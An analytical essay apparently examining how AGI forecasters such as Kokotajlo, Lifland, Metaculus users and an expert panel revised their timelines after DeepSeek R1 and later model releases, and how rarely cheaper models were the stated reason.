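*AI 2027* predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project's latest revision puts the gap at about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its forecasters suspect the true gap is larger, because a four-month lag would imply that a Chinese developer already had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and they doubt any did.

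### What forecasters did after R1

Research on the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped run in the 2010s found that the most accurate forecasters tended to update often and in small steps. Weaker forecasters more often repeated their first estimate or made rare, large changes. Small updates partly reflect a good first estimate, so making them would not by itself make a poor forecast accurate. The tournament forecasters also learned within months whether they had been right, while people who predict an AI milestone for the 2030s won't get feedback that quickly.

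Forecasts of AGI have moved in much larger steps. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, have published the best record of dated forecasts with reasons. The table lists the changes they made after R1, except minor ones they didn't explain.

| Date | Forecaster | Change in median AGI date | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | An argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work |
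| April 2025 | Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | Results from two forecasting models |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to a model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029 | A discussion with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 to 2030 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |
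| April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years sooner | Longer time horizons and better coding agents |
| Later in 2026 | Both | Slightly sooner | Faster programming with AI, and developers' revenue |

In the weeks after R1, Kokotajlo moved the date a year later, mainly because of the argument about benchmarks. Kokotajlo suspected that signs of slower gains from larger training runs had made that argument more convincing. Neither forecaster named a cheaper model as a reason for any of these changes.

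Kokotajlo (2026) revised forecasts of AI progress in April 2026, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's new tasks and newly tested models pointed to faster progress, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon needed to automate programming from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. With G at 24, an efficiency surprise would have to be about fivefold to move a date as far.

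Cost announcements affect their later method even less. It starts with how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the speed-up is 2 times today, that full automation is reached at 20 times, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. The speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. A cheaper training run changes this calculation only if it leads to better programming tools.

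Metaculus's forecast for general AI also moved later, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by late January 2026, according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. Wiblin argued that this happened because reasoning models had improved at mathematics and programming but not much at messier tasks, and because much of their gain came from longer and more expensive thinking, which developers could not keep extending at the same rate. Cost therefore influenced the debate as an obstacle to further progress. The two forecasts are a year apart, so they can't show how Metaculus users responded to R1.

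*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during that period, which allowed a comparison of forecasts made before and after the announcement. The survey could not measure how forecasts responded to DeepSeek's R1 because it closed on the day DeepSeek released the model.

Opinion swung back early in 2026. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' February update to Wiblin's article, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the reasons. The model matched or beat larger ones on important benchmarks at a quarter of the cost. The update adds that costs are falling so fast that thinking time too expensive today may soon be affordable. But it gives at least as much weight to new coding agents and to the large models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day. A forecast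 has moved too far if the forecaster can predict that it will reverse, and Wiblin thought both swings had probably overshot.

### What moved the expert panel?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists in summer 2025, and again nine months later in spring 2026, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They answered on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Of the 264 people in these two groups who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15 per cent raised it by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than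 a point.

The institute's summary doesn't give the panellists' reasons for these shifts, so we can't tell from it whether cheaper AI contributed to the shifts. They also concern AI's impact, not the date of AGI, and the period covers many releases.

The same survey does contain a sharp surprise about AI ability. When it opened on 20 April, the longest task that an AI could complete with 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours long, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so one model had covered most of the expected rise in under three weeks. A result like that is direct evidence of what the best models can do, whereas inferring the same thing from an efficiency claim takes several uncertain steps.

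### How often was efficiency the reason?

The eight changes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the Metaculus shift of 2025 and the swing of early 2026 give us ten forecast revisions with published explanations. One of the explanations includes a cheaper model among its reasons, and none treats an efficiency announcement as the main reason. The best available estimate is therefore that a cheaper model contributes to one in ten revisions, but this rests on few cases. Even if the cases were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from almost zero to 45 per cent. They are not independent, because two colleagues made most of the revisions and one article, with its update, explains the rest.

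The low count may reflect good forecasting, since forecasters who already assumed falling costs had little reason to mention them. It may also understate how much efficiency matters. When a developer uses a better method to train a stronger model, forecasters cite the higher benchmark score or longer time horizon as their reason for changing a forecast. OpenAI's o1 changed the pace of progress through a new training method, but most forecasters treated it as a jump in what AI could do.
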